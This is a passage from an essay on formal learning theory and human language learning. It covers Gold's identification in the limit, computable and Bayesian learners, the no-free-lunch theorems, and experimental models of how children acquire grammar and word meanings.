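In 1967 Mark Gold, who was studying how anyone could acquire a language, defined a kind of success called identification in the limit. Hilary Putnam developed the same idea independently. The learner receives an endless sequence of data, one item at a time, and names a hypothesis after each item. It succeeds if at some point it names the correct hypothesis and never changes it afterwards. The learner need not know that it has succeeded. Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science finds the right answer. He also notes that the definition treats the learner as a black box, so it applies to any process that turns data into hypotheses.

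Suppose that each hypothesis predicts every item in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and that the set of hypotheses is countable, meaning they can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. If the correct hypothesis is on the list, a learner with unlimited computing power is certain to find it by enumeration, which means always naming the first hypothesis on the list that fits all the data so far. If the first correct hypothesis is number 40, each of the 39 before it will eventually make a wrong prediction. Once they all have, the learner will stay with number 40 for good.

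Bayesian updating works just as well. Suppose the hypotheses on the list have priors of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on, and the third is correct. The data eventually refute the first two. The hypotheses from the third onwards started with a total probability of 0.01, and the third had 0.009 of that, so its probability is now at least 0.9. It approaches 1 as the data refute more of its rivals. Any prior works if it gives every hypothesis on the list a probability above zero. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Gordon Belot describes this kind of Bayesian as a learner by enumeration who also tracks how plausible each hypothesis is.

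Both methods need data that will eventually refute every false hypothesis, and a child who hears only correct sentences may not get such data. Consider a family of languages whose only word is "la". One language allows sentences of any length, and each of the others has a maximum length. A speaker repeats "la" until the learner names the language with a maximum of one word, then adds "la la" until the learner names the language with a maximum of two, and so on. The learner has to change its answer each time, because otherwise it would fail if the shorter language were the real one. It therefore never settles on an answer, although every sentence it hears belongs to the language without a maximum. Gold used this argument to prove that no learner, however powerful, can learn every language in the family from correct sentences alone.

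A respectable rule can also fail a learner with unlimited computing power. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), an ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. If she follows Popper and keeps her conjecture until the evidence contradicts it, she may keep the wrong one for ever, because any finite number of black swans could be exceptions. She would do better to switch whenever more than 70 percent of the swans she has seen are the other colour. No sensible scientist would insist on Popper's rule in this case, so the example is only weak evidence that rational rules can prevent success, and the results about computable learners are stronger evidence.

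### Checking whether a hypothesis fits

A computable learner is one that a computer program could implement. Suppose its hypotheses are also programs, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a program is correct if it prints the sequence the learner is seeing. To find out whether program 17 fits the first hundred items, the learner has to run it. The program might print sixty correct items and then pause. It may never print another item, or it may need another hour, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which in every case. The learner may therefore wait forever if it keeps running the program, or reject a correct hypothesis if it stops.

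A computable learner by enumeration can avoid this problem by working from a list of programs that never get stuck, but the list will always leave out some sequence that such a program can print. Because a program must produce the list, another program can use it to compute a new sequence. The first item is the opposite of the first item in the first sequence on the list, the second is the opposite of the second item in the second sequence, and so on. This program never gets stuck, and its sequence differs from every sequence on the list.

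Learning by enumeration obeys the consistency requirement that every hypothesis the learner outputs must fit all the data so far. This requirement is close to Stich's example of a normative rule of inference.

Belot describes a class of sequences, known since the early 1970s, that is useful for testing it. A sequence is self-describing if the number of 0s before its first 1 is the number of a program that prints the whole sequence. For example, a self-describing sequence that begins with seventeen 0s and a 1 is printed by program 17. A simple learner can learn all of these sequences by waiting for the first 1, counting the 0s before it, and naming the program with that number from then on. It never runs the program to check whether it fits the sequence. Given a sequence that began with seventeen 0s and a 1 but was not self-describing, it would keep naming program 17 whatever came next.

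No computable learner that meets the consistency requirement on all possible data can do as well, because some sequence makes it change its hypothesis at every step. At any point, the next item could be a 0 or a 1. No hypothesis fits both, so the learner must output different programs in the two cases, and at least one of these differs from its current program. Choosing an item that forces a change each time produces the sequence.

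A program can print this sequence because it can run the learner to compute the learner's responses. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows that such a program can also use its own number, so it can begin by printing that many 0s and then a 1. The sequence is therefore self-describing, and the learner never settles on a hypothesis for it.

Limiting the rule to data that the learner might actually meet would not always help. A defender of the requirement could propose this limit because the simple learner never names a program that conflicts with the data when the data really are self-describing. But Belot credits Rolf Wiehagen with observing in 1976 that some learnable classes cannot be learned by any computable learner whose hypotheses always fit the data. One such class consists of sequences of whole numbers in which the last number above 1 is the number of a program that prints the whole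 sequence. A learner can master it by always naming the latest number above 1. If the data begin 5, 0, 1, 1, 8, it names program 5 and then program 8, and it will be right once the last such number has appeared. In the meantime, program 5 may have contradicted the data. Any finite string of numbers could begin a sequence in this class, so the limit would exclude no data.

These learners do what Stich thought possible: they get the right answer every time by breaking a rule of inference that looks compulsory. But it is hard to call them irrational. A sensible person who knew that the last large number identified the program would also name that program, without waiting indefinitely to see whether it fitted the data. The examples show only that the consistency requirement is a bad rule for some computable learners. The "water" child is still the better example of a learner succeeding by steps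 nobody could defend.

### A machine can follow Bayes' rule or succeed

A learner with unlimited computation may lose no reliability by following Bayes' rule. John Earman conjectured in 1992 that if any reliable method exists for a problem, a reliable Bayesian method exists too. According to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in June 2026, Cory Juhl proved this in 1997 for problems with only two possible observations, but the general case is still open.

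For machines the answer is different. Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, call a learner mechanical if a Turing machine, Turing's simple model of a computer, could simulate it. They describe a problem of inductive inference about which four things are true:

- (a) There is a Bayesian learner, though not a mechanical one, that solves it.
- (b) There is a mechanical learner, though not a Bayesian one, that solves it.
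- (c) There is a mechanical learner whose behaviour on the problem is Bayesian.
- (d) There is no mechanical Bayesian learner that solves it.

In other words, a machine can follow Bayes' rule on this problem, and a machine can solve it, but no machine can do both.

By the third part of the theorem, a learner facing Osherson, Stob and Weinstein's problem can follow the rule, but cannot both follow it and get the answer. Lopez-Wild argues in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* that a rule no computable agent can satisfy is not a norm for real agents, because people can only be obliged to do what they can do. This is a good reason to excuse a learner from a rule it cannot follow, but it does not excuse the learner here.

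Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, found a related and stranger case. Their hypothesis predicts exactly one result for every observation, yet no program can work out all the predictions. A program can still test the hypothesis by checking the observations against one another. It will eventually reject the hypothesis if it is false and will never reject it if it is true. Each observation contains a value and information that helps check how the values fit together, but the check may need values that have not arrived yet. An observation at stage 10 might contradict the hypothesis without the program being able to detect it until stage 500.

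Bayes' rule does not allow this delay, because the probability of a hypothesis must drop to zero as soon as the data contradict it. Suppose a program assigned the hypothesis zero probability at exactly that point, and never while the data agreed with it. Somebody could then work out the hypothesis's predictions by running the program on possible strings of observations and crossing out every string that led it to assign zero. Any remaining string would be what the hypothesis predicts. But no program can work out these predictions, so no program can be this kind of Bayesian.

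More computing power would not help much. Kelly and Schulte extend the result to every Bayesian whose probabilities are arithmetically definable (specifiable by a finite formula about whole numbers), including many that no computer could run. None of these Bayesians has probabilities that approach 1 whenever the hypothesis is true and 0 whenever it is false. Schulte concludes that a computable learner may need a different strategy from an ideal one, and that getting as close as possible to the ideal can be a mistake.

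Kelly and Schulte require success on every possible stream of data, which is a demanding standard. They point out that each Bayesian still assigns probability 1 to its own success, and they leave readers to decide whether their standard is too strict or the probabilistic one too lenient. They also constructed the hypothesis for this proof, and do not know whether any hypothesis of interest to scientists behaves like it. Their result is still a serious objection to the claim that rational updating can never hurt. However, waiting for more data seems a reasonable response to a contradiction that one cannot yet detect, so the program that succeeds is no more irrational than the learner that counts 0s.

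### Predicting without naming

All these learners have to name a hypothesis or give a verdict on one. A learner that only has to predict the next item can be right every time without settling on a program, since it can switch between programs that print the same sequence. Belot studies this task for sequences of 0s and 1s. Learning by enumeration still falls short, because no computable learner that uses it can predict all the self-describing sequences. Bayesians do much better here than in the earlier tasks. For every computable predictor, there is a computable Bayesian who makes exactly the same predictions.

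In Belot's construction, the Bayesian starts by giving the next item a 0.5 probability of being 0 and runs the other predictor in the background. If the predictor outputs "0", the probability rises slightly, and if it outputs "1", the probability falls slightly. The longer the output takes, the smaller the change. An output after one step moves the probability by 0.01, and an output after three steps moves it by 0.0001. If the predictor never produces an output, the probability stays at exactly 0.5. A program can calculate the probability to any number of decimal places, because after enough steps a later output could no longer affect them.

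The result is a coherent prior, and the Bayesian updates it correctly. If we count a probability of 0 above 0.5 as a prediction of 0, and one below 0.5 as a prediction of 1, the Bayesian is right whenever the other predictor is. But it can be right a million times in a row and still give its next prediction a probability of only 0.5001.

Belot proves that on harder problems, a computable Bayesian cannot always keep its probabilities away from 0.5. Suppose that on every sequence in some class, its predictions were eventually correct and its probabilities eventually stayed out of the range from 0.4 to 0.6. One could then move the cut-off from 0.5 to a number in that range that the Bayesian never gives as a probability. The resulting predictor would always give an answer, and Belot shows that such predictors can master only the classes that enumeration can handle. So if a Bayesian masters the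 self-describing sequences, then for any band around 0.5, however narrow, its probabilities will keep returning to that band on some of these sequences.

The learner also has to ignore something it knows. To predict every self-describing sequence, it must give some prior probability to sequences that no program could print, even when it has been certain from the start that a program could print the one it will see. Many Bayesians think a rational person's prior should reflect everything she knows, so they would have to count this as a fault.

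This is like the psychologist who works backwards from an answer to a prior. The other predictor makes all the predictions, and the Bayesian's probabilities only restate them. The construction proves that Bayes' rule need not limit a computable predictor's success, but it gives no reason to think that the rule contributes to that success.

As Belot also discusses, enumeration fails for reasons beyond tricks like sequences that contain the number of their own program. In 1975 Karlis Podnieks described a predictor whose share of mistakes falls towards zero on every sequence that a program can print. After n items, it considers only programs with numbers up to the logarithm of n to base 2, which is about 20 programs after a million items. It runs them side by side, waits for the first one to reproduce all the data and print a further item, and predicts that item. Each program can cause at most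 one mistake. By contrast, no computable learner by enumeration is guaranteed to do better than guessing on all of these sequences.

### Coherence without learning

Coherence and Bayes' rule are not enough to lead a learner to correct answers. Someone who treats every sequence as tosses of a fair coin will, after seeing a thousand 1s in a row, still give a probability of 0.5 to the next item being 1. Her probabilities are coherent, as the accuracy argument requires, and she updates them exactly by Bayes' rule. The logician George Boole made essentially this point in 1854 about drawing balls from a bag. If each ball is equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others, then past draws give no information about future ones.

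She is easy to criticize, because she was sure from the beginning that there was no pattern to find. In 1986 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman described a more troubling case. A learner measures the same quantity repeatedly, and each measurement contains a random error. She doesn't know the quantity or how the errors are distributed, so she needs a prior for both, and Diaconis and Freedman gave her a kind that statisticians used in practice. They proved that for some error distributions she never finds the quantity, and her probabilities concentrate around wrong values on either side of it as the measurements accumulate.

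An invented case with simpler mathematics shows how this can happen. A machine prints whole numbers at random, and each number has a 1/√(k + 1) chance of being larger than k. One number in ten is above 99, and one in a hundred is above 9,999. The learner gives a prior of 0.5 to a hypothesis that gives every number some chance but has the wrong probabilities. She divides the other 0.5 among hypotheses that have a cap. Each rules out numbers above its cap and gives the rest their true probabilities, scaled up to total 1. A cap of 1 gets a prior of 0.25, a cap of 2 gets 0.125, and so on, halving each time. A hypothesis with a high enough cap is as close to the truth as we like.

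After 100 numbers, the largest will typically be about 21,000. That rules out every lower cap, and the remaining caps had a total prior of about 1 in 2²¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if each number doubles their odds against the wrong hypothesis on average, 100 numbers improve those odds by a factor of only 2¹⁰⁰. More data makes this worse. With ten times as many numbers, the exponent in their favour grows tenfold, but the largest number, and so the exponent against them, grows about a hundredfold. She ends up practically certain of the wrong hypothesis even though she has calculated everything correctly.

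She would have been safe if she had given the exact truth a probability above zero. But there are uncountably many possible sets of chances, and a prior can do this for only countably many of them. She also had no warning, because her confidence that she would succeed came from the same prior. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under quite general conditions, a coherent learner gives a probability of 1 to eventually finding the truth.

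### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, seem to imply that no way of learning is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the idea with a bowl of oatmeal. Each morning somebody predicts whether her oatmeal will be tasty, going only by the mornings before. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting. Every rule has the same record:

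| Wrong predictions in three days | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 |

Whatever a rule predicts on a given morning, one of the two possible outcomes will make it right and the other wrong. So if all 8 histories are equally likely, every rule will be wrong half the time on average. This includes rules that seem absurd, such as predicting the opposite of whatever has happened so far. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. He argued, for example, that cross-validation, which chooses between methods by testing them on held-back data, has no more formal justification than choosing whichever method does worst on the test.

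Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the conclusion depends on treating all histories as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. The woman with the coin made the same assumption. Wolpert thought the users of a method had to show that the world is more favourable than this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he must justify his own assumption, and they are surely right, since there is no more reason to believe in a world without patterns than in one with them.

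Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker conclusion, that no method that uses only data is good in every situation. For each such method, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. But many standard methods also require the user to supply assumptions. Bayes' rule needs a prior, and other methods need a set of candidate rules to choose from. They argue that one should judge such a method by how well it does if the assumptions are correct. Suppose three days' oatmeal always comes from one batch, so it is tasty every day or on none of them. Someone who predicts that each day will be like the day before will be wrong at most once, on the first morning, while someone who predicts the opposite will be wrong at least twice. The first method is therefore better, given the assumption about batches.

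Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that justifying the assumption may require further assumptions, and so on without end. But a person can investigate an assumption about batches, for instance by asking the shop, whereas nobody knows how to investigate whether nature as a whole is uniform.

By their standard, the "water" child's method is a good one in her village, because it depends on an assumption about her elders that is true there. This holds even though she has never considered the assumption and could not defend it.

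### Limited data

The results about Gold's kind of success concern learners that go on forever, and they have little to do with how well a learner performs in a finite time. Schulte describes a rule for estimating how often a coin comes up heads. For the first 1,000 tosses the estimate is 100%, whatever the results, and after that it is the proportion of heads so far. In the long run this rule is as reliable as using the proportion from the start, but it would be useless to anyone who had to stop after 900 tosses. Conversely, a learner that is bound to fail eventually on some peculiar sequence may do very well on everything it meets in a lifetime.

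Time limits also make checking much easier. If a learner knows that the correct program prints each item within a second, it can run every candidate for a second per item and discard any that are too slow. Belot cites a theorem of Lenore and Manuel Blum that enumeration can learn exactly those classes whose members a program can compute quickly, in a certain technical sense. A child or a computer that only has to find patterns it could itself produce at a reasonable speed can therefore obey the consistency requirement and still find them all. So the theorems give no reason to expect that real learners break it.

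A finite learner lacks the time and data to go through the possibilities. Podnieks's predictor does not consider program 100 until after 2¹⁰⁰ items, which is more than 10³⁰. Useful guarantees for small amounts of data depend on narrowing the possibilities beforehand. Under Valiant's theory, 100 examples were enough to choose among 1,000 rules because one of the rules was always right.

Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, discusses the more realistic case in which every rule may be wrong some of the time. By a standard calculation, if a learner has 1,000 rules and picks the one with the fewest mistakes on a little over 2,200 examples, there is at least a 97 percent chance that its error rate will be no more than 10 percentage points above that of the best rule. Sterkenburg notes that requiring learners to be computable does not seem to change such results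 very much. But the guarantee is only relative to the best of the 1,000 rules. If that rule is wrong 40 percent of the time, the learner may choose one that is wrong half the time, even though its method of choosing was sensible.

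## How people learn words and grammar

The learners in these theorems are imaginary machines. Linguists and psychologists have also described learners meant to resemble children, in enough detail to calculate how often these learners succeed and to check whether people behave the same way.

### Changing one setting at a time

Many linguists in Chomsky's tradition think that grammars differ only in a limited number of settings, called parameters, and that a child learns a grammar by finding the right settings. Gibson and Wexler (1994) studied a simple way of doing this, the triggering learning algorithm. The learner has one grammar at a time and no memory of earlier sentences. She proceeds as follows:

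1. Start with any combination of settings.
2. If the current grammar can analyse the next sentence, keep it.
3. If it can't, choose one setting at random and change it.
4. If the new grammar can analyse the sentence, keep the change. Otherwise go back to the old setting.

Their example had three settings: whether the subject comes first or last, whether the verb comes before or after the object, and whether the verb must then move to second place in the sentence, as it does in German. Three settings with two values each give eight grammars. In English the subject comes first, the verb comes before the object, and the verb-second rule is off.

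The learner can get stuck even though she follows a procedure that a cautious scientist might approve of. She changes her grammar only when a sentence contradicts it, changes as little as possible, and accepts only changes that help. Suppose a child learning English has a grammar with the order verb, object, subject and the verb-second rule switched on. Her grammar can analyse "She reads books", because the rule puts "reads" in second place and lets the subject come first. It can't analyse "Today she reads books", where the verb is third. To do that, she would have to put the subject first and also switch off the verb-second rule. Making only the first change gives "Today reads she books", and making only the second gives "Today reads books she". Neither change helps by itself, so she rejects both and never learns English.

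Niyogi and Berwick (1996) showed that any learner of this kind is a Markov process, a random walk in which the chance of each step depends only on the current position. This let them calculate exactly how many sentences a learner needs to be very likely to reach the right grammar, though in some cases no number is enough.

Suppose that English has twelve equally common kinds of simple sentence, with or without an adverb at the start, with or without an auxiliary verb, and with no object, one or two. The chance that a child will get stuck depends on where she starts:

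| Starting grammar | Chance of getting stuck |
|---|---|
| Any of the four with the subject first | 0 |
| Verb, object, subject | 1/3 |
| Object, verb, subject | 3/5 |
| Verb, object, subject, with verb-second | 1 |
| Object, verb, subject, with verb-second | 1 |

If a learner starts with one of the eight possible grammars at random, she has a 37 percent chance of never learning English. Starting with the verb-second rule off reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since she may switch the rule on too early.

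A less principled search does better. Whenever the learner hears a sentence she can't analyse, she switches to a random one of the eight grammars, without checking whether it is an improvement. She can't get stuck, because she will eventually leave every wrong grammar. With the twelve kinds of sentence above, she needs about ten sentences on average to reach English. The triggering algorithm is faster from some starting points and slower from others, but more than a third of the learners who use it never reach English.

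The random search is Sampson's learner without memory, and it works here only because there are just eight grammars. With thirty settings there would be more than a billion grammars, and the learner would need at least a billion sentences on average. The triggering algorithm's caution does harm only because the learner forgets. A learner who remembered a few dozen sentences and compared all eight grammars with them would soon see that only one fitted.

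### Rewarding whichever grammar works

Yang (2018), in *Three Equations*, reviews a model he had first proposed in 2002, the variational learner. His learner has several grammars at once, each with a probability, and uses one of them at random to analyse each sentence. If it works, its probability rises, and if it fails, its probability falls. With two grammars, A and B, whose probabilities are p and q, the rule when she tries A is:

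If A can analyse the sentence: new p = p + γq, new q = (1 − γ)q

If A cannot: new p = (1 − γ)p, new q = q + γp

When she tries B, the letters change places. The learning rate γ is a small number that sets the size of each change. Psychologists have used the same rule since 1951 to model how animals learn from rewards. Yang comments that the child doesn't need to calculate how often a grammar fails, just as a mouse doesn't need to tabulate its chances of getting a food pellet.

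Suppose that A is the grammar of English and B is like the grammar of Chinese, which lets speakers leave out a subject that is obvious from the context. A child starts with both at 0.5, and γ is 0.1:

| Sentence | Grammar she tries | Result | p (English) | q (Chinese-like) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She reads books" | B | works | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| "It is raining" | B | fails | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| "She reads books" | A | works | 0.55 | 0.45 |

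"It is raining" counts against B because "it" refers to nothing, and a Chinese speaker would leave it out.

The first step is a mistake by any normative rule. Both grammars can analyse "She reads books", so the sentence is no reason to prefer either, but the child raises the probability of B simply because she tried it. These mistakes cancel out on average. She tries A with probability p, which raises p by γq, and tries B with probability q, which lowers p by γp, so the average change is pγq − qγp = 0. After "It is raining", by contrast, q falls by a tenth whichever grammar she tried. On average, only sentences that distinguish the grammars change the probabilities, as Bayes' rule would require, although the child never works out which sentences those are.

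She learns much more slowly than a Bayesian, who would drop B after one such sentence if sure that B could never produce it. Yang reports that these sentences make up about 1 percent of what English-speaking parents say to children. If γ is 0.001, the average probability of the wrong grammar halves only about every 69,000 sentences. He thinks this explains why English-speaking children leave out as many as 30 percent of their subjects until about age three. Since γ could have almost any small value, the delay alone is weak evidence for the model.

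The way children leave out subjects is better evidence. Researchers recorded the speech of a boy called Adam over a long period. He asked 120 questions that began with a question word and had no subject, and 114 of them were about when, where, why or how, such as "Where go?" When he asked about the object of a verb, as in "What are you eating?", he included the subject in 209 of 215 questions. Chinese restricts leaving out subjects in a similar way, so Adam seems sometimes to have used a grammar that nobody around him spoke. This supports the idea of competing grammars, but it doesn't support Yang's particular rule for adjusting them, because other gradual learners would go through the same stage.

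### One guess about a word

A child who hears "dog" may be looking at a dog, a ball, a shoe and her father. Many psychologists have thought that she remembers them all and compares them with what she sees the next time she hears the word. In 2007 Chen Yu and Linda Smith tested adults on nonsense words. In the hardest version, people saw four objects and heard four words at a time, without being told which went with which. After hearing each word six times, they picked the right object out of four 53 percent of the time. When they learned from three objects at a time they were right 76 percent of the time, and with two, 89 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent. Yu and Smith concluded that people consider several possible meanings at once, but they tested people only at the end of the learning period.

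In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011) recorded a guess after every exposure to a word. They used 40-second videos of parents talking to infants, with the sound off and a beep where the parent had said the word. First, 37 adults tried to guess each word from a single video. At least half the viewers guessed correctly for only 7 percent of the videos, and fewer than a third guessed correctly for 90 percent of them.

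In the next experiment, 64 other adults saw five videos for each word, mixed with videos for other words. A nonsense word replaced the beep. Three groups saw one clear video and the same four unclear ones for each word, but each group saw them in a different order.

| Position of the clear video | Correct final guesses |
|---|---|
| First | 37% |
| Third | 9% |
| Fifth | 10% |

The order of the five videos would make no difference to anyone who remembered them all and weighed them equally. People behaved as though they had made one guess and tried to confirm it. Those who guessed wrong on a video that most others got right did no better on the next video than those who guessed wrong on an unclear one.

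People's guesses about the clear video were right 66 percent of the time when it came first, but only 22 percent of the time when it came last, after four unclear ones. Medina and colleagues then gave 35 new people a break of one to three days before the final, clear video, and accuracy on it rose to 47 percent. The unclear videos had apparently given people false ideas that interfered with their guesses until they forgot them.

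Muted videos are hard to follow, so people might track alternatives in easier conditions. *Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) used pictures instead. In its first experiment, 15 students heard sentences such as "Oh look, a zud!" and clicked on one of five pictures. They heard each of twelve nonsense words five times, and the right object was always among the pictures. Students who had chosen correctly the last time they heard a word were right again 47 percent of the time. Those who had chosen wrongly were right 21 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing, so they had not remembered the right object from the time before, even though they had seen it.

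Two further experiments made the task easier. With two pictures on the screen, a student who chose the wrong one needed to remember only the other. Yet after a wrong choice, the 29 students in the second experiment were still guessing when they next chose among five pictures. In the third, 63 students saw only two pictures at a time, several times in a row, and after a mistake they were still right only about 50 percent of the time. After a correct choice, they were right 78 percent of the time on the second occasion, rising to 93 percent by the fifth. Students in the third experiment did look at the right object longer than at the other one even if they had not chosen it before, which hints that they remembered more than their choices showed. Clicking did not seem to cause the effect, since 47 people who did not click until the fourth exposure did about as well as the others.

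Trueswell and colleagues call the procedure propose-but-verify. The learner guesses one meaning for a word, keeps it if the object is there the next time she hears the word, and otherwise guesses again. This resembles Win-Stay, Lose-Sample, except that she picks a new guess at random from the objects in front of her, ignoring earlier evidence.

She may also forget her guess. If she remembers it with probability α and otherwise picks one of five pictures at random, her chance of repeating a correct choice is α + (1 − α) × 0.2. People who had chosen correctly for the first time were right 41 percent of the time on the next occasion, so α was about 0.26. After two correct choices in a row, α rose to about 0.71. People therefore forget most first guesses, including correct ones, but usually remember a guess that has been confirmed once.

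### When keeping less is enough

Propose-but-verify is too fragile for ordinary life. A child who has learned "bat" at a baseball game would drop the meaning at the zoo, and would drop it again whenever somebody asked "Where is the bat?" with no bat in sight. Stevens, Gleitman and colleagues (2017), in *The Pursuit of Word Meanings*, proposed a sturdier version called Pursuit. For a new word, the learner picks the object in view that is least likely to have a name she already knows. After that, she tests only the meaning with the highest score:

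- If the object is there, its score A rises to A + γ(1 − A), and she ignores everything else.
- If it isn't, its score falls to A(1 − γ), and she picks one object in view at random and raises its score.

She counts a word as learned when one meaning has a large enough share of the word's total score. A single failure doesn't erase a well-supported meaning, but another meaning can overtake it if the failures continue.

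Stevens and colleagues compared Pursuit with propose-but-verify and two models that store every pairing of a word with an object in view. One was a 2010 model by Afsaneh Fazly and two colleagues, and the other was a modified version of it. They used two sets of recordings. The Rollins recordings show mothers and infants playing with toys, and the researchers used 496 utterances to tune the models and another 184 to test them. The Cartmill recordings are 560 short videos of 56 families at home. Their possible meanings were the words that about 15 adults had guessed from each muted video. The Cartmill scenes had an average of 7.4 possible meanings, compared with 3.1 in the Rollins recordings.

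The table gives each model's F-score, which combines the share of its word meanings that were right with the share of learnable words it learned. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Rollins, tuning | Rollins, test | Cartmill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose-but-verify | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Fazly's model | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Modified version | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Pursuit | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

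Propose-but-verify learned many of the right words, but it also gave meanings to all the other words, including "the", so only 3 or 4 percent of its meanings were right. Stevens and colleagues did not score any Bayesian model. They left out one by Michael Frank, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum because it finds the best vocabulary only after processing all the recordings, whereas people in experiments have to guess as they go.

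Pursuit did about as well as Fazly's model on new data while storing much less. The researchers attribute this to wrong meanings diluting the support for the right one. Suppose a child hears "dog" ten times. The dog is there every time, the family cat is there eight times, and each scene also contains two things that never appear again. A learner who counts everything gives the dog 10 points, the cat 8 and the other things 20 in total. The dog then has only 26 percent of the points, which may not reach the threshold. A Pursuit learner who guesses the dog the first time gives it every point.

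This explains the models' scores, but it doesn't show that remembering more is a disadvantage in itself. The counts contain the answer, because the dog was never missing and the cat was missing twice. The counting model doesn't use this difference because it accepts a meaning only if that meaning has a large share of the total. The Pursuit learner also took a risk, because if she had guessed "cat" first, she would have confirmed it most of the time and might well have kept it.

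Simulations with artificial scenes support this more limited reading. When scenes had three possible meanings on average and always included the right object, Fazly's model scored 0.71 and Pursuit scored 0.45. When scenes had fifteen possible meanings and included the right object 80 percent of the time, Fazly's model scored 0.09 and Pursuit scored 0.31. Keeping less information, as Pursuit does, lowers scores when the evidence is clear and raises them when it is confusing.

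The models that store everything also learn too well to resemble people. In simulations of Yu and Smith's experiment, they were right at least 96 percent of the time, even with four objects on the screen. Pursuit was right 71 percent of the time and propose-but-verify 54 percent, compared with 53 percent for people. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that the other models could match people better if they had worse memories.

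A 2013 experiment by Judith Koehne and two colleagues is harder to dismiss. One object appeared every time a given nonsense word did, and another appeared half the time. In the final test, the object that had always appeared was missing, and people chose from eight others. They picked the one that had appeared half the time more than 40 percent of the time if they had guessed it at least once before, and otherwise about as often as chance. So people can remember a meaning they guessed and later gave up, as Pursuit implies and propose-but-verify does not, but they apparently don't remember one they never guessed.

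### Evidence that people weigh alternatives

A child who knows which object a word refers to must still work out what else the word covers. If somebody points at a Dalmatian and says "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Xu and Tenenbaum, in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, argue that neither eliminating hypotheses nor building up associations can explain how people learn words with overlapping meanings from a few examples. All three meanings of "fep" fit the Dalmatian, so elimination cannot choose between them.

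A learner can still distinguish between them using Bayes' rule. Suppose that one dog in five is a Dalmatian, and that the learner gives "Dalmatian" a prior of 0.1 and "dog" a prior of 0.9. After one Dalmatian, the probability that "fep" means Dalmatian is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.36. After three, it is 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2³), or about 0.93. The probability rises because three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant any dog.

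In experiments by Xu and Tenenbaum, adults and children applied a new word more narrowly after three similar examples than after one. Propose-but-verify can't explain this, because someone who first guessed that the word meant "dog" would find that every Dalmatian fit the guess and would have no reason to change it.

John Spencer and three colleagues reported in 2011 that the effect disappeared when people saw the examples one at a time, which is how children usually meet them. In 2018, Molly Lewis and Michael Frank published twelve experiments with 600 people and found that the timing didn't matter, but the order of the trials did. The effect therefore seems real but sensitive to how experimenters present the task. It is good evidence that people take account of how likely the examples are under different meanings, but it doesn't show that they calculate probabilities, since a habit of choosing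 the narrowest category that covers several examples would give much the same answers.

*An Integrative Account of Constraints on Cross-Situational Learning* (Yurovsky and Frank, 2014) reports direct evidence that people remember meanings they didn't choose. In experiments similar to those of Trueswell and colleagues, the second time a word occurred, the screen showed exactly one object from the first time, either the one the person had chosen or one she had passed over. People did much better when it was the object they had chosen, but they also picked a passed-over object more often than chance. Their memory of passed-over objects faded as the number of objects and the delay increased, until people behaved as though they had kept only a single guess. Trueswell and colleagues had put eleven other trials between two occurrences of a word, whereas Yurovsky and Frank used seven or fewer.

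Stevens and colleagues reply that Pursuit is a core mechanism, which short-term memory can supplement when a word soon comes up again. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to tell apart from one in which people track several meanings and quickly forget most of them. Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which two- and three-year-olds showed no sign of remembering the object they had not chosen, even with only two objects and two trials in between.

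The disagreement has continued. *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, a 2023 review, still presents gradual association and propose-but-verify as the two most influential accounts. *Seeking Meaning*, an August 2025 paper on verbs, cites many studies in which adults, children and infants combined information across situations, but it also questions how far such laboratory results apply to the real world.

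People may also revise a guess rather than replace it. In a pilot experiment for *Slow mapping words as incremental meaning refinement* (2024), adults learned invented words for family relations from examples on a family tree. The order of the examples had mixed effects, but each person's new idea of a word's meaning tended to be an edited version of the old one. This is similar to how the triggering algorithm changes one setting at a time. Revising a guess saves effort, but the learner, like the algorithm, can get stuck if the right answer is two changes away.

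### Frugal or irrational?

Most of these learners ignore evidence, forget it or use only part of it, but they don't take it to support the wrong conclusion. A student who keeps "bear" as the meaning of "zud" because a bear appears again has a sensible reason, even if she has forgotten the other four pictures. Such forgetting is excusable, because nobody could remember everything in view each time a parent speaks.

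Stich had in mind a worse kind of learner, one that misuses evidence. The variational learner comes closest to this when it rewards a grammar for analysing a sentence that a rival grammar could also have analysed. These rewards cancel out, so they don't help it find the right grammar. It succeeds because of the sentences that distinguish the grammars.

The people who watched four unclear videos before the clear one did far worse on it than people who saw it first. They could have done as well simply by forgetting the earlier videos, so evidence that should at worst have been useless made them less accurate. This is a failure of rationality, but it led to wrong answers, whereas Stich's child reaches the right grammar by irrational steps.

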